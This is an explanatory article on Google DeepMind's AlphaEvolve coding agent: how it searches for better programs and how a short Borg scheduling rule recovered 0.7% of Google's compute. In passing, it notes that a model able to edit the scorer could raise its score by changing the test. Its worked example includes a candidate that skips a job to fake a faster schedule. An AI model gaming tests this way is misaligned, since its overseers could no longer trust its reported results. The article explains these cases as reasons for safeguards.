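# AlphaEvolve and the automated optimization of Google's training and data-center infrastructure

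## What did Google report, and what do the terms mean?

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent, a software system that writes and revises programs largely on its own. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced it on May 14, 2025. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to the program, the test scores each changed version, and an evolutionary search builds on the best ones. Because the test is automatic, the system suits problems in which a computer can measure success, such as making a program faster or a circuit smaller.

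Google DeepMind's blog post *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced that, on a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The post also listed four results from Google's data centers, chips and AI training. *AlphaEvolve*, a white paper by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) dated two days later, explained what each figure measures.

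| Component changed | Reported gain | What the gain is a percentage of | In production in May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule in Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines | 0.7% recovered, on average | The computing resources of all Google's data centers together | Yes, for over a year |
| Rule for dividing up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | 23% speedup on average; 1% less training time | For the 23%, the operation's performance under the earlier, expert-designed rule; for the 1%, Gemini's overall training time | Yes |
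| Arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip | Fewer bits in the circuit; Google published no percentage | Not applicable | No; engineers had integrated it into an upcoming chip |
| Compiler-generated code for attention, a core operation of language models | 32% speedup; 15% for the steps just before and after | The performance of the unmodified code, for one model configuration running on GPUs | Google reported no deployment |

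The two documents differ slightly on the last row, where the blog post has "up to" 32.5%.

All of these figures are Google's own. Anyone can check the mathematical results, which the company posted in a public notebook, but the infrastructure percentages depend on measurements inside Google. The 0.7% is the best supported of these percentages because Novikov and colleagues estimated the gain in a simulator, tested the rule on recent data that the search had not used, and measured the effect across Google's data centers after the rollout. For the 23%, they timed the operation on real chips. The white paper has no comparable account of how they arrived at the 1%.

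### From the data center to the training run

Compute is the processing capacity, measured in machine time or operations, that data centers supply for training and running software. A data center holds many thousands of machines. Each has general-purpose processors (CPUs) and memory, and some also have specialized chips for AI. Google's fleet is all the machines in its data centers. The fleet runs Search, YouTube, Gemini and the services that Google Cloud rents to customers, and the 0.7% is a share of the whole fleet's compute.

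Work arrives at the fleet as jobs, each with a request, for example four processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A scheduler decides which machine will run each job. Google's scheduler, Borg, first finds the machines that can take the job. It then ranks them and, other objectives aside, sends the job to the one with the highest score. A poor ranking wastes capacity. Suppose a machine has eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory free. The example job would use all the memory and leave four processors idle, because no new job can run without memory. Engineers call such leftovers stranded resources. The program that AlphaEvolve found changes only the ranking step. It is a heuristic, a short rule that gives good decisions quickly without guaranteeing the best one.

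The second row of the table concerns accelerators, which are chips built for arithmetic on large grids of numbers, or matrices. Neural networks, the mathematical structures behind models such as Gemini, consist mostly of this arithmetic, and general-purpose processors do it slowly. The best-known accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which Nvidia and others sell. Google uses GPUs as well as a chip it designs itself, the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit).

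A kernel is a small, heavily used program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. The matrices in a large model are too big for the chip's fast memory, so the kernel works through them block by block. The choice of blocks is called the tiling. With small blocks, the kernel has to fetch data many times, which is slow, but blocks that are too large do not fit in the fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better heuristic for choosing the tiling, without changing the multiplication itself.

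A training run is the process that produces a model. The network starts with billions of adjustable numbers set more or less at random. At each step, the accelerators process a batch of data, compare the network's predictions with the right answers, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this step for weeks or months on thousands of accelerators. Each step uses many different kernels, so speeding up one of them by 23% can shorten the whole run by only 1%. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users' requests. The attention result in the last row applies to inference.

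A training run reaches the fleet as a set of jobs, which the scheduler assigns to machines. Accelerators in those machines execute kernels, and circuits in the accelerators do the kernels' arithmetic. How widely an improvement applies depends on which of these layers it changes. A better scheduling rule affects nearly everything Google runs, while a better tiling helps only the work that uses that kernel. The attention result covers a single configuration of a single model, although Novikov and colleagues describe that model as "highly impactful". A circuit change reaches every chip of its generation, but only after the chips are manufactured and installed.

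Adding the percentages together would therefore be a mistake. If, hypothetically, training Gemini took up a tenth of the fleet, a 1% saving on training would free 0.1% of the fleet, one seventh of what the scheduling rule recovers. Google DeepMind published no figure for the real share, so outsiders cannot put the two results on a common scale.

### Why a fraction of a percent matters

For a company with a hundred servers, 0.7% is less than one machine, but it amounts to far more for Google because of how much Google spends. On October 28, 2026, Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, reaffirmed a forecast of $195 billion to $205 billion in capital spending for the year. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) reports spending of $132 billion in the first nine months, more than double the amount a year earlier. Most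 of the money goes to data centers, servers and AI chips. Quarterly spending rose from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, without falling in any quarter, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026).

The midpoint of the capital spending forecast is $200 billion, and 0.7% of that is $1.4 billion. This figure gives a sense of scale but isn't an estimate of Google's savings, because capital spending also covers land and buildings, and the fleet includes machines from earlier years. The scheduling rule is also based only on processors and memory, while much of the new spending goes to accelerators. The 0.7% figure dates from when the fleet was smaller. Even after a heavy discount for these differences, the amount is very large for seven lines of code.

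The recovered capacity may also be worth more than its price, since Google cannot always buy capacity as fast as it wants. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) told investors that Google was still "supply constrained", meaning that customers wanted more of its AI models than it had the machines to serve. Capacity that a better scheduler recovers is available at once, in buildings that already have power and cooling. The gain also recurs, because Google pays for the search once and the resulting program then runs continuously. Novikov and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing these components.

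Similarly, one percent of a 100-day training run is one day. Pichai described a network that lets Google's cloud customers join a million accelerators at several sites into one supercomputer. On a cluster a tenth of that size, one day is 100,000 chip-days, or more than 270 years of work for a single chip. By then, Google had done several more months of engineering and had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of a training run.

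A fleet that doubled in size over a year would grow by 0.7% in less than four days. Google has not said how fast its capacity is growing, and doubling spending does not mean doubling the number of machines. But at anything near the current pace of construction, the scheduling rule provides only as much compute as days or weeks of building would add. It can be worth a great deal of money and still make little difference to how much compute Google has.

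### From FunSearch to a commercial product

The main dates are these:

- 2023: Google DeepMind presents FunSearch, the direct predecessor of AlphaEvolve, which also paired a language model with an evolutionary search.
- Spring 2024 or earlier: Google puts the new scheduling rule into production.
- May 14, 2025: Google DeepMind announces AlphaEvolve. The white paper carries the date May 16.
- December 9, 2025: Google Cloud, the division that rents computing to other companies, offers AlphaEvolve to selected customers in a private preview.
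- May 7, 2026: Google DeepMind publishes a report on the first year's results.
- July 9, 2026: AlphaEvolve becomes generally available on Google Cloud.

FunSearch could evolve one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and its test had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve handles hundreds of lines in any programming language, with tests that can run for hours on accelerators. Most of the infrastructure work needed these added capabilities. Judging a TPU kernel requires timing it on a TPU, and hardware engineers write circuits in Verilog rather than Python. The scheduling rule, however, was well within FunSearch's length limit.

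Novikov and colleagues attribute that rule to "an early version" of AlphaEvolve. Their white paper describes a system that uses Gemini 2.0 models, which Google began releasing in December 2024. The rule was already in production by the spring of that year, so older and weaker models almost certainly wrote it. The rule, the best known of the four results, is therefore poor evidence of what the 2025 system could do, and even poorer evidence about the system of late 2026.

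The headline numbers have also stayed the same as the product has developed. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), which introduced the private preview, repeated the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures from seven months before. Google DeepMind's report on the first year, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the agent as a core component of Google's infrastructure and adds results on chip design, caches, database storage and compilers, but it gives no new figure for the share of the fleet recovered or for Gemini's training time. Google may have made further gains in both without publishing them, but the public record has only one measurement of each, from May 2025 or earlier.

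### Two open questions

Such gains might compound, because the Gemini models propose the changes and one of those changes made Gemini's training faster. Google DeepMind pointed out this loop in its announcement. In principle, Google could use the compute saved in training for a better model or a longer search, which could then find the next saving. But the gains compound only if one 1% saving helps to cause another. Establishing that requires knowing how much of the second round's improvement would have come anyway from new chips, more engineers or a bigger budget.

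The other question is whether rivals can obtain the same gains. Google has published the scheduling rule in full, described the method in a white paper and is selling the tool. But the rule suits Google's mix of jobs and machines, and the search that produced it relied on a simulator and records of the fleet's past workloads, neither of which any other company has. Competitors might be able to use the programs themselves, the method, or only the knowledge that the method works.

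## How does AlphaEvolve search for better programs?

Evolutionary search is much older than language models. The hard part used to be altering the candidate programs, the versions of the code that compete in the search. Older systems chose random edits, such as swapping one operation for another, from a fixed menu that experts had to design for each kind of problem. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which replaced the menu with a language model. A model trained on large amounts of human code tends to make changes that a programmer might try. AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's design and enlarges nearly every part of it.

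### What the user supplies

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem in ordinary language, a complete starting program, and a function called `evaluate` that scores candidates. In an invented example, the program has to divide six jobs between two processors so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The jobs take 6, 4, 9, 4, 20 and 9 minutes.

```
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def assign(jobs):
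    plan = [[], []]
    for i, job in enumerate(jobs):
        plan[i % 2].append(job)
    return plan
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def evaluate():
    jobs = [6, 4, 9, 4, 20, 9]
    plan = assign(list(jobs))
    if sorted(plan[0] + plan[1]) != sorted(jobs):
        return {"score": float("-inf")}
    return {"score": -max(sum(plan[0]), sum(plan[1]))}
```

The two comments mark the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program between them assigns jobs to the processors alternately. It has to run, but it doesn't have to be good. Google DeepMind allows starting functions that only return a constant. Everything outside the comments stays fixed, including `evaluate`. If the language model could edit the scoring, the easiest way to get a high score would be to change the test.

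This evaluator checks that the plan contains every job exactly once, then returns the negative of the finishing time because AlphaEvolve always maximizes. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the manual for the commercial version, tells users to negate anything they want to minimize, such as delay or memory use. The evaluator also passes `assign` a copy of the job list, since a candidate could otherwise delete the longest job from the original and still pass the check.

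Users also have to decide what kind of program to evolve. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly evolved programs that search for mathematical objects, such as dense packings of shapes, and gave each program a fixed time to search, for example 100 seconds. A call to a language model takes more time and computation than testing one packing, but a single call can produce a search program that tries millions of packings. Evolved search programs of this kind found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, known since 1969.

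Setting up a search correctly takes several attempts. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. The interface included an assistant that drafted the program and evaluator from a written description, but internal tests showed that neither the description nor the draft was always correct the first time. Since a full search can take days, the designers added a trial run so that users could catch mistakes before starting one.

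### One cycle of the search

Once the user has supplied these pieces, AlphaEvolve repeats the following loop:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose a parent and some inspirations from the database
    build a prompt from them, with their scores
    ask a language model for a change to the parent
    apply the change to get a child program
    run evaluate on the child
    store the child and its scores in the database
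```

AlphaEvolve draws on a database of the programs found so far. It selects one parent, which is the program to change, and a few inspirations, which are other programs that did well. It puts these programs, their scores, and instructions for proposing a change into a prompt, the text that the language model receives.

Google DeepMind illustrates the step with a program that trains a neural network to recognize images. The prompt contains the parent program, which has an accuracy of 0.862, and an earlier program with an accuracy of 0.796. The model's reply begins with the rationale that the network is small, so more layers should help it pick up finer features. It then enlarges the network from three blocks of layers to six and replaces the method for adjusting the network's numbers during training.

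The model writes each change as a pair of passages, the exact text to find in the parent and the text to put in its place. For the job example, a reply might contain this:

```
find:          plan[i % 2].append(job)
replace with:  min(plan, key=sum).append(job)
```

The new line gives each job to whichever processor has less work so far. In a file of several hundred lines, this format means the model doesn't have to copy the unchanged lines and risk introducing errors. For very short programs, users can have the model write out the whole block instead.

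AlphaEvolve then applies the change and runs the evaluator on the child. Many children fail to run or score worse than their parents. The promising ones go into the database, where they can become parents or inspirations, so small improvements accumulate. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices resulted from 15 successive changes.

AlphaEvolve processes many prompts, replies and tests at once, starting new cycles before earlier ones end. Google DeepMind tuned it for the total number of ideas tested rather than the speed of any single cycle. The Cloud version runs up to 30 candidates in parallel, with a limit of 100,000 programs or seven days. Scores tend to rise quickly at first and then level off, according to Bäuerle and colleagues.

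### What goes into the prompt, and which models answer it

Besides programs and scores, a prompt can contain background material such as equations, code samples or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also vary the wording at random, using alternatives the user has written, because identical prompts tend to produce similar replies. It can show the model what happened when a program ran, as well as the score. In Google's tutorial for new users, which packs circles into a square, a candidate whose circles overlap gets a score of minus infinity and a sentence explaining the fault. AlphaEvolve includes that sentence in later prompts so the model can avoid the mistake.

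AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its prompts. In a separate step, the language model suggests instructions and context for future prompts, and AlphaEvolve stores these in a second database and evolves them much as it evolves programs. In the job example, a useful suggestion might be to consider the order of the jobs before assigning them. Google DeepMind calls this process meta prompt evolution and thinks it could produce instructions that a human prompt writer would not think of.

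The 2025 system divided the prompts between two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced most of the candidates, while Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was slower but more capable, occasionally produced a better one. With a fixed budget, using only Pro would mean testing fewer candidates, and using only Flash would miss changes it couldn't produce.

The weaker model may do more than increase the number of proposals. Georgiev and colleagues found that a run with only strong models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used cheap models as well. One explanation they suggest, but did not test separately, is that different models propose different kinds of change, so even a model with worse ideas on average adds variety.

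Google has replaced the models several times since. The Cloud service's default was Gemini 2.5 Flash until the end of June 2026, then Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from September 29 Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since October 26 it has been a model that Google Cloud lists as `gemini-4-argon`. The default is now a single model, but customers can still combine two and set the share of prompts each one gets. An example in the manual sends nine prompts in ten to Gemini 3.8 Flash and the rest to Gemini 3.1 Pro. These settings apply to the Cloud service, and Google's internal searches may use other models.

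### How the evaluator saves time and combines several scores

Testing a candidate program can take far longer than writing it, so AlphaEvolve lets users arrange tests in stages of increasing difficulty. A candidate reaches the next stage only if it does well enough in all the earlier ones. Suppose a full test takes an hour and a quick one takes a minute. Testing 1,000 candidates fully would take 1,000 hours. If the quick test eliminates nine candidates in ten, the total falls to about 117 hours. But a program that does poorly on small cases might have been the best on large ones, so users have to choose early stages that predict the later results.

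Tests can also run on many machines at once. Google DeepMind considers it practical to use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate, and spreading that work over 100 machines cuts the wait to about an hour. A child cannot become a parent until it has been scored, so a search with slow tests gets through few generations, however many candidates it tests in parallel.

An evaluator may return several scores, such as speed and memory use. One program then beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The programs that no other program beats form the Pareto frontier, and Cloud customers can set how often AlphaEvolve draws parents from it. Google Cloud recommends three to five scores because comparisons work less well with more.

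Google DeepMind found that scoring programs on several measures often helped even when the user cared about only one. It suggests this may be because programs that excel on different measures tend to work differently, so including them in a prompt gives the model more varied examples. A user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as the simplicity of the code, and add that grade to the other scores.

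### Three generations of the example

The starting program in the job example gives jobs of 6, 9 and 20 minutes to one processor and jobs of 4, 4 and 9 minutes to the other. The last job finishes after 35 minutes, so the score is −35. The table shows one possible search starting from this program.

| Generation | Candidate | Parent | Finishing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Alternate between the processors | None | 35 minutes | −35 |
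| 1 | A: give each job to the processor with less work | Starting program | 30 minutes | −30 |
| 1 | B: sort the jobs, longest first, then alternate | Starting program | 33 minutes | −33 |
| 2 | C: sort as in B, then assign as in A | A, with B as inspiration | 28 minutes | −28 |
| 2 | X: as A, but leave out the 20-minute job | A | 19 minutes | Minus infinity |
| 3 | D: as C, then exchange jobs, up to two at a time, while that helps | C | 26 minutes | −26 |

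Candidate X finishes first only because it skips the longest job, so the evaluator rejects it. An evaluator that measured only time would have ranked X above every program that ran all the jobs.

Program C assigns the 20-minute job and two 4-minute jobs to one processor, and two 9-minute jobs and a 6-minute job to the other. Neither moving one job to the other processor nor swapping one job for another shortens the schedule. The schedule is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, although a better solution exists. Program D reaches a better schedule by exchanging the two 4-minute jobs for the 6-minute one, which leaves each processor with 26 minutes of work. No program can do better, because the jobs total 52 minutes and there are two processors.

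A current Gemini model would probably write C or D on its first attempt. Real problems require many more steps to get from the starting program to a good one. A real evaluator would also use many sets of jobs, because a program that does well on these six might do badly on others.

### Why the database keeps weaker programs

Program B scored worse than A but supplied half of C. If the database had kept only the best program, it would have deleted B, and the model would have had to come up with sorting again. A search over programs can reach a local optimum, just as a schedule can, where every small change to the best program lowers its score and finding a better one requires going through worse programs first. The database therefore has to keep some worse programs, while the search still spends most of its effort on good ones. Google DeepMind took ideas for this from two older methods, MAP-Elites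 and island populations.

MAP-Elites keeps the best solution of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it with robots. The user wants a fast robot and chooses traits in which designs differ, such as height and weight. These traits define a grid, with one cell for tall and heavy robots, another for tall and light ones, and so on. The procedure picks a random occupied cell, alters a copy of the robot in it, and measures the copy's traits and speed. The copy takes the cell that matches its traits if that cell is empty or if the copy is faster than the robot there.

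So a slow, heavy robot competes only with other heavy robots, and a faster light one cannot displace it. This protects designs that may lead to better ones. Mouret and Clune argue that the best way to reach a good design in one cell may be to start from a design in a very different cell. In what they called preliminary experiments on three kinds of problem, the method also tended to find a better overall design than searches that aimed only for the single best one.

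For programs, the traits have to describe code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, mentions program length and code complexity. The job example would need only one trait, which is whether the program sorts the jobs first. Program A would replace the starting program in the "does not sort" cell, and B would be the only candidate for the "sorts" cell until C arrived.

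Island populations keep groups of programs separate. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe in detail the version used in FunSearch. Every island begins with a copy of the starting program. Each prompt uses programs from a single island, and the resulting child stays there, so the islands come to contain different kinds of programs. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best programs and empties the worse half. It restarts each emptied island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This way, an island that has stopped improving is eventually restarted from a better program, and a good program cannot take over the whole population before different approaches have had time to develop on other islands.

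Within an island, FunSearch favors high scores without insisting on them. It groups programs that get identical scores on all the test inputs, and then draws a group at random with probability

P(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

where s(i) is the score of group i and the sum covers every group j on the island. T, the temperature, controls how strongly a higher score counts. Take an island that holds only A and B, with scores of −30 and −33. At a temperature of 3, FunSearch would pick B about 27% of the time. At 0.5, it would pick B about once in 400 draws. The temperature falls steadily as the island accumulates programs and then jumps back up, so periods of wide exploration alternate with periods of refining the best programs. Inside the chosen group, shorter programs have a better chance.

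Google DeepMind has published the source code of FunSearch's evolutionary procedure. But it describes AlphaEvolve's database in a single paragraph that names the two methods without giving formulas or settings, so anyone rebuilding the system has to work those out.

### What changed from FunSearch

Google DeepMind's own comparison of the two systems comes down to these differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
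|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Test of one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Model replies in a search | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | The strongest available, which improve the results |
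| Material in the prompt | Earlier programs only | Also background on the problem and test results |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The number of model replies matters most in practice. Romera-Paredes and colleagues needed about a million for their results, and kept the cost down by using a fast model and running the tests on about 150 cheap processors. Some problems still took many attempts, and only 4 of 140 runs found their record solution to one problem in eight dimensions. If each test took an hour on an accelerator, a million tests would take one chip 114 years. A few thousand would take months on one chip, or days on a few dozen.

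Thousands of candidate programs can be enough, though some runs produce more. The payments company Klarna tried roughly 6,000 over three weeks to speed up its machine-learning training, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports. Bäuerle and colleagues mention runs that produce many tens of thousands, which is still far below FunSearch's million.

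A stronger model needs fewer attempts because more of the changes it proposes are worth testing, and a fuller prompt gives it more information to use. Google DeepMind's experiments with parts of the system switched off support both explanations, but they covered only two mathematical problems.

### Where the method works

AlphaEvolve can improve a program only if a computer can score it. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the program database and the component that builds the prompts, while the customer has to design and build the evaluator that scores the programs. The evaluator runs on the customer's own machines, which send the scores back to Google.

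The score also has to show partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give mathematical proof as an example of a problem FunSearch could not handle. A proof checker can confirm a finished proof, but it cannot easily rank two failed attempts by how close they came, so its results cannot guide the search toward a proof. Georgiev and colleagues report similar trouble with AlphaEvolve on problems whose score does not improve smoothly. In the job example, a test that only checked whether the schedule took 26 minutes would have given A, B and C the same result, leaving no basis for choosing C over the others as a parent.

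Much valuable work does not meet these requirements. Only some laboratory experiments can run in a simulator or under automatic control. InfoQ notes that the quality of ordinary business software often depends on human judgment, while Google's published customer cases all had a number to optimize, such as the length of a warehouse route or the error of a forecast. AlphaEvolve can use grades from a language model, but Google DeepMind has not optimized it for problems that depend on them.

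Data-center software fits the method unusually well. Engineers already measure it constantly in seconds, bytes and watts, and they can often test a change on recorded work before it reaches a live machine. However, Google Cloud advises customers not to start with highly optimized code, because it leaves little room for improvement. Google's own engineers nevertheless started with such code for at least the scheduler and the TPU circuit, using the scheduling rule already running in Borg and a circuit that specialists had already refined.

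## How did a short scoring rule recover 0.7% of Google's computing capacity?

Google had been improving Borg for more than a decade before AlphaEvolve worked on it. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) described a system that ran hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Borg manages machines in groups called cells. The median cell had about 10,000 machines, so recovering 0.7% of its capacity would be like adding about 70 machines. Google's engineers had already replaced Borg's first scoring rule with one that packed jobs better, which left less for AlphaEvolve to gain.

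### Packing jobs into machines

Placing jobs on machines resembles bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. Google DeepMind treated it as vector bin packing with two variables, processors and memory. Each job is an item that needs some of both, and each machine is a bin that can take the job only if it has enough of each.

Capacity goes to waste when jobs that need a lot of the same resource are placed on the same machine. Suppose two empty machines each have 16 processors and 64 GB of memory. Two memory-heavy jobs arrive, each needing 4 processors and 32 GB, followed by two processor-heavy jobs, each needing 12 processors and 32 GB. If Borg puts both memory-heavy jobs on the first machine, they use all its memory, and its remaining eight processors sit idle. The next job goes to the second machine and leaves 4 processors and 32 GB free there. The last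 job has to wait, although the two machines together have exactly the 12 processors and 32 GB it needs. If Borg had put the memory-heavy jobs on different machines, all four jobs would have fit with nothing left over.

Schedulers rely on heuristics because trying every arrangement is impractical on a real cluster. Even 20 jobs and 10 machines allow 10²⁰ assignments, and computer scientists know of no fast method that always finds the best one. Borg also has to place each job without knowing which jobs will follow. *Scheduling Jobs with Random Resource Requirements in Computing Clusters* (2019) describes another difference from the textbook bin-packing problem, which has unlimited bins and items that never leave, while a cluster has a fixed number of machines and reuses the space of jobs that finish.

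One common heuristic, best fit, sends each job to the fullest machine that can still take it. This keeps some machines empty for large jobs, but in the example it would put the second memory-heavy job next to the first and strand the eight processors. Worst fit spreads jobs out by sending each one to the emptiest machine. This leaves each machine room for a sudden rise in load, but the free space on any one machine may be too small for a large job.

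Borg originally used a rule close to worst fit. By 2015 it used a hybrid designed to reduce stranded resources, and Verma and colleagues found that it packed Google's jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. AlphaEvolve started from the rule in production at the time of its search, which may have been a later version of the hybrid. Google DeepMind published the rule AlphaEvolve found but not the one it started from.

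### The rule and a worked example

For a given job and machine, let

c = processors the job needs / processors free on the machine

m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

The rule is then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favors the machine with the highest score, which is the one closest to zero because every score is negative. Google DeepMind published a plot of the scores but did not explain why the formula works, so the interpretation that follows is inferred from the formula.

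The table shows the scores of four machines for a job that needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 processors, 72 GB |
| B | 8 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 processors, 8 GB |
| C | 4 processors, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 | Nothing |
| D | 5 processors, 32 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 processor, 24 GB |

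Machine D gets the lowest score because the job would leave it with one free processor and 24 GB of free memory. Most of that memory would sit idle unless another job needed a lot of memory and almost no processing.

The ratio terms, m/c and c/m, account for most of this penalty. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when c equals m. The job then takes the same share of both free resources, so the free processors and memory stay in the same proportion as before. The penalty for a mismatch grows slowly at first. The sum rises by only 0.009 if one share is 1.1 times the other, but by 0.5 if it is twice the other and by 2.25 if it is four times the other.

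Among machines that match the job equally well, the other two terms, c and m, determine the ranking. Their sum is small when the job takes a small share of the machine's free resources, so A scores higher than B. Machine C, which the job would fill exactly, gets the lowest score a perfectly matched machine can have, whereas best fit would have chosen it.

The formula also limits how far extra room can make up for a bad match. The sum c + m lies between 0 and 2, because a job cannot take more than what is free. Once one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the ratio terms alone exceed 4. The machine then scores below C and every other perfectly matched machine, however much room it has.

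In the earlier example with two machines, the rule produces the arrangement that fits all four jobs. Once the first memory-heavy job is running, its machine has 12 processors and 32 GB free. The second memory-heavy job scores −4.67 on that machine and −3.25 on the empty one, so it goes there. Each machine then has exactly enough room for one processor-heavy job.

The same preference for roomy machines can also block large jobs. If two small jobs with balanced needs arrive when two identical machines are empty, the rule puts one on each, as worst fit would, and a job that needs a whole machine then cannot run. The rule did well on average over Google's own jobs, so such cases presumably do less harm than the stranding it prevents, or other parts of Borg handle them. The formula also ignores disk space, network capacity and how long the job will run.

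### How Borg uses the score

Borg applies the rule only after a separate check has found the machines that can run the job. This check covers free resources and any special requirements, such as a particular type of processor. A bad scoring rule can therefore waste capacity or make jobs wait, but it can't put a job on a machine without enough memory. Google DeepMind describes the resulting decisions as effectively "correct by construction". This made the rule a convenient target for automatic search, since the evaluator had to measure only how well a candidate rule packed jobs, not whether each placement was allowed.

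Borg also ranks machines by criteria other than packing. In the 2015 system, it tried to avoid interrupting other jobs and to spread the copies of a program over different power supplies, so that one failure would not stop them all. It also favored machines that already had the job's software, because installing software took about 80% of a job's typical startup time of around 25 seconds. To save time in large cells, Borg checked machines in random order until it had found enough suitable ones and then chose the best of those, so it could miss a better machine elsewhere in the cell.

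*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail for virtual machines, the simulated computers that Google Cloud rents to customers. Borg applies its criteria for placing them in a strict order, using each criterion only to break ties left by the ones before it. Packing comes near the end of the list so that improving it never worsens the more important criteria. This order also limits how much a new packing rule can gain, because the rule matters only when several machines tie on every earlier criterion. Google DeepMind did not publish where AlphaEvolve's rule falls in Borg's ranking.

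### From the simulator to the live fleet

AlphaEvolve's evaluator tested candidate rules in a simulator fed with historical snapshots of the jobs and available capacity across the fleet, because testing every rule on live data centers would have been slow and risky. The later test on more recent, unseen snapshots guarded against overfitting, in which a search that tries many formulas picks one that happens to suit the quirks of the data used to score them. The risk was lower than usual because the formula is simple, with no constants to adjust and four terms that count equally.

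Google DeepMind did not identify the simulator, but Google has long had good ones. One of them, Fauxmaster, loads a saved state of a cell and runs a complete copy of Borg's central control software with simulated machines. Verma and colleagues used it to compare scheduling policies by a method called cell compaction, in which they repeatedly removed machines at random and repacked all the jobs from scratch until the jobs no longer fitted. A better policy could run the same jobs on fewer machines. They ran 11 trials on each of 15 cells, and at one point their experiments used 200,000 processor cores.

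*Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin of Borg that Google built later. The twin also starts from saved states, runs the scheduling algorithm, and calculates how much work the cluster gets done per unit of computing. Each run takes 1 to 18 hours, and more hardware doesn't shorten this because the steps must run in sequence. Testing 1,000 candidate rules on one cluster would therefore take at least 1,000 hours of simulation, although many tests could run in parallel. A simulator that tracks only processors and memory could be much faster.

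The new rule beat the old one on the recent snapshots, and according to Google DeepMind, measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. The company did not explain how it made those measurements, which matters because the effect of a scheduling change is hard to isolate. Jobs and machines change constantly, so a cluster may pack better one month because its users are running different programs.

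Ling and colleagues faced this problem with another change to Borg. For some measurements, they applied their algorithm to half of the machines in a pool (a group of machines that hosts one type of virtual machine) and compared the halves. But they could measure stranded resources accurately only for a whole pool, so for those they applied the algorithm to an entire pool and compared the outcome with a statistical forecast of what would have happened without it. The algorithm reduced processor stranding by an estimated 3%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49% to 5.5%.

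The 0.7% is an average over the whole fleet, so it is probably much less noisy than a result from one pool. But the algorithm that Ling and colleagues tested also affected stranding, and it went into production in early 2024, at about the same time as AlphaEvolve's rule. If the 0.7% came from a simple comparison of the fleet before and after the rollout, it could include some of that algorithm's effect. The figure's agreement with the simulator's prediction is some reassurance, because an unrelated change would be unlikely to produce the same gain.

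### Why Google preferred readable code

The main alternative was deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high score. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve's code performed better, but gives no figures for the comparison. It also chose the rule because it was easy to deploy and its decisions were easier to understand. If a job ends up on an unexpected machine, an engineer can work out why with a calculator, as in the table above. A neural network would reach the same decision through thousands or millions of learned numbers, which makes mistakes harder to trace and unusual cases harder to predict.

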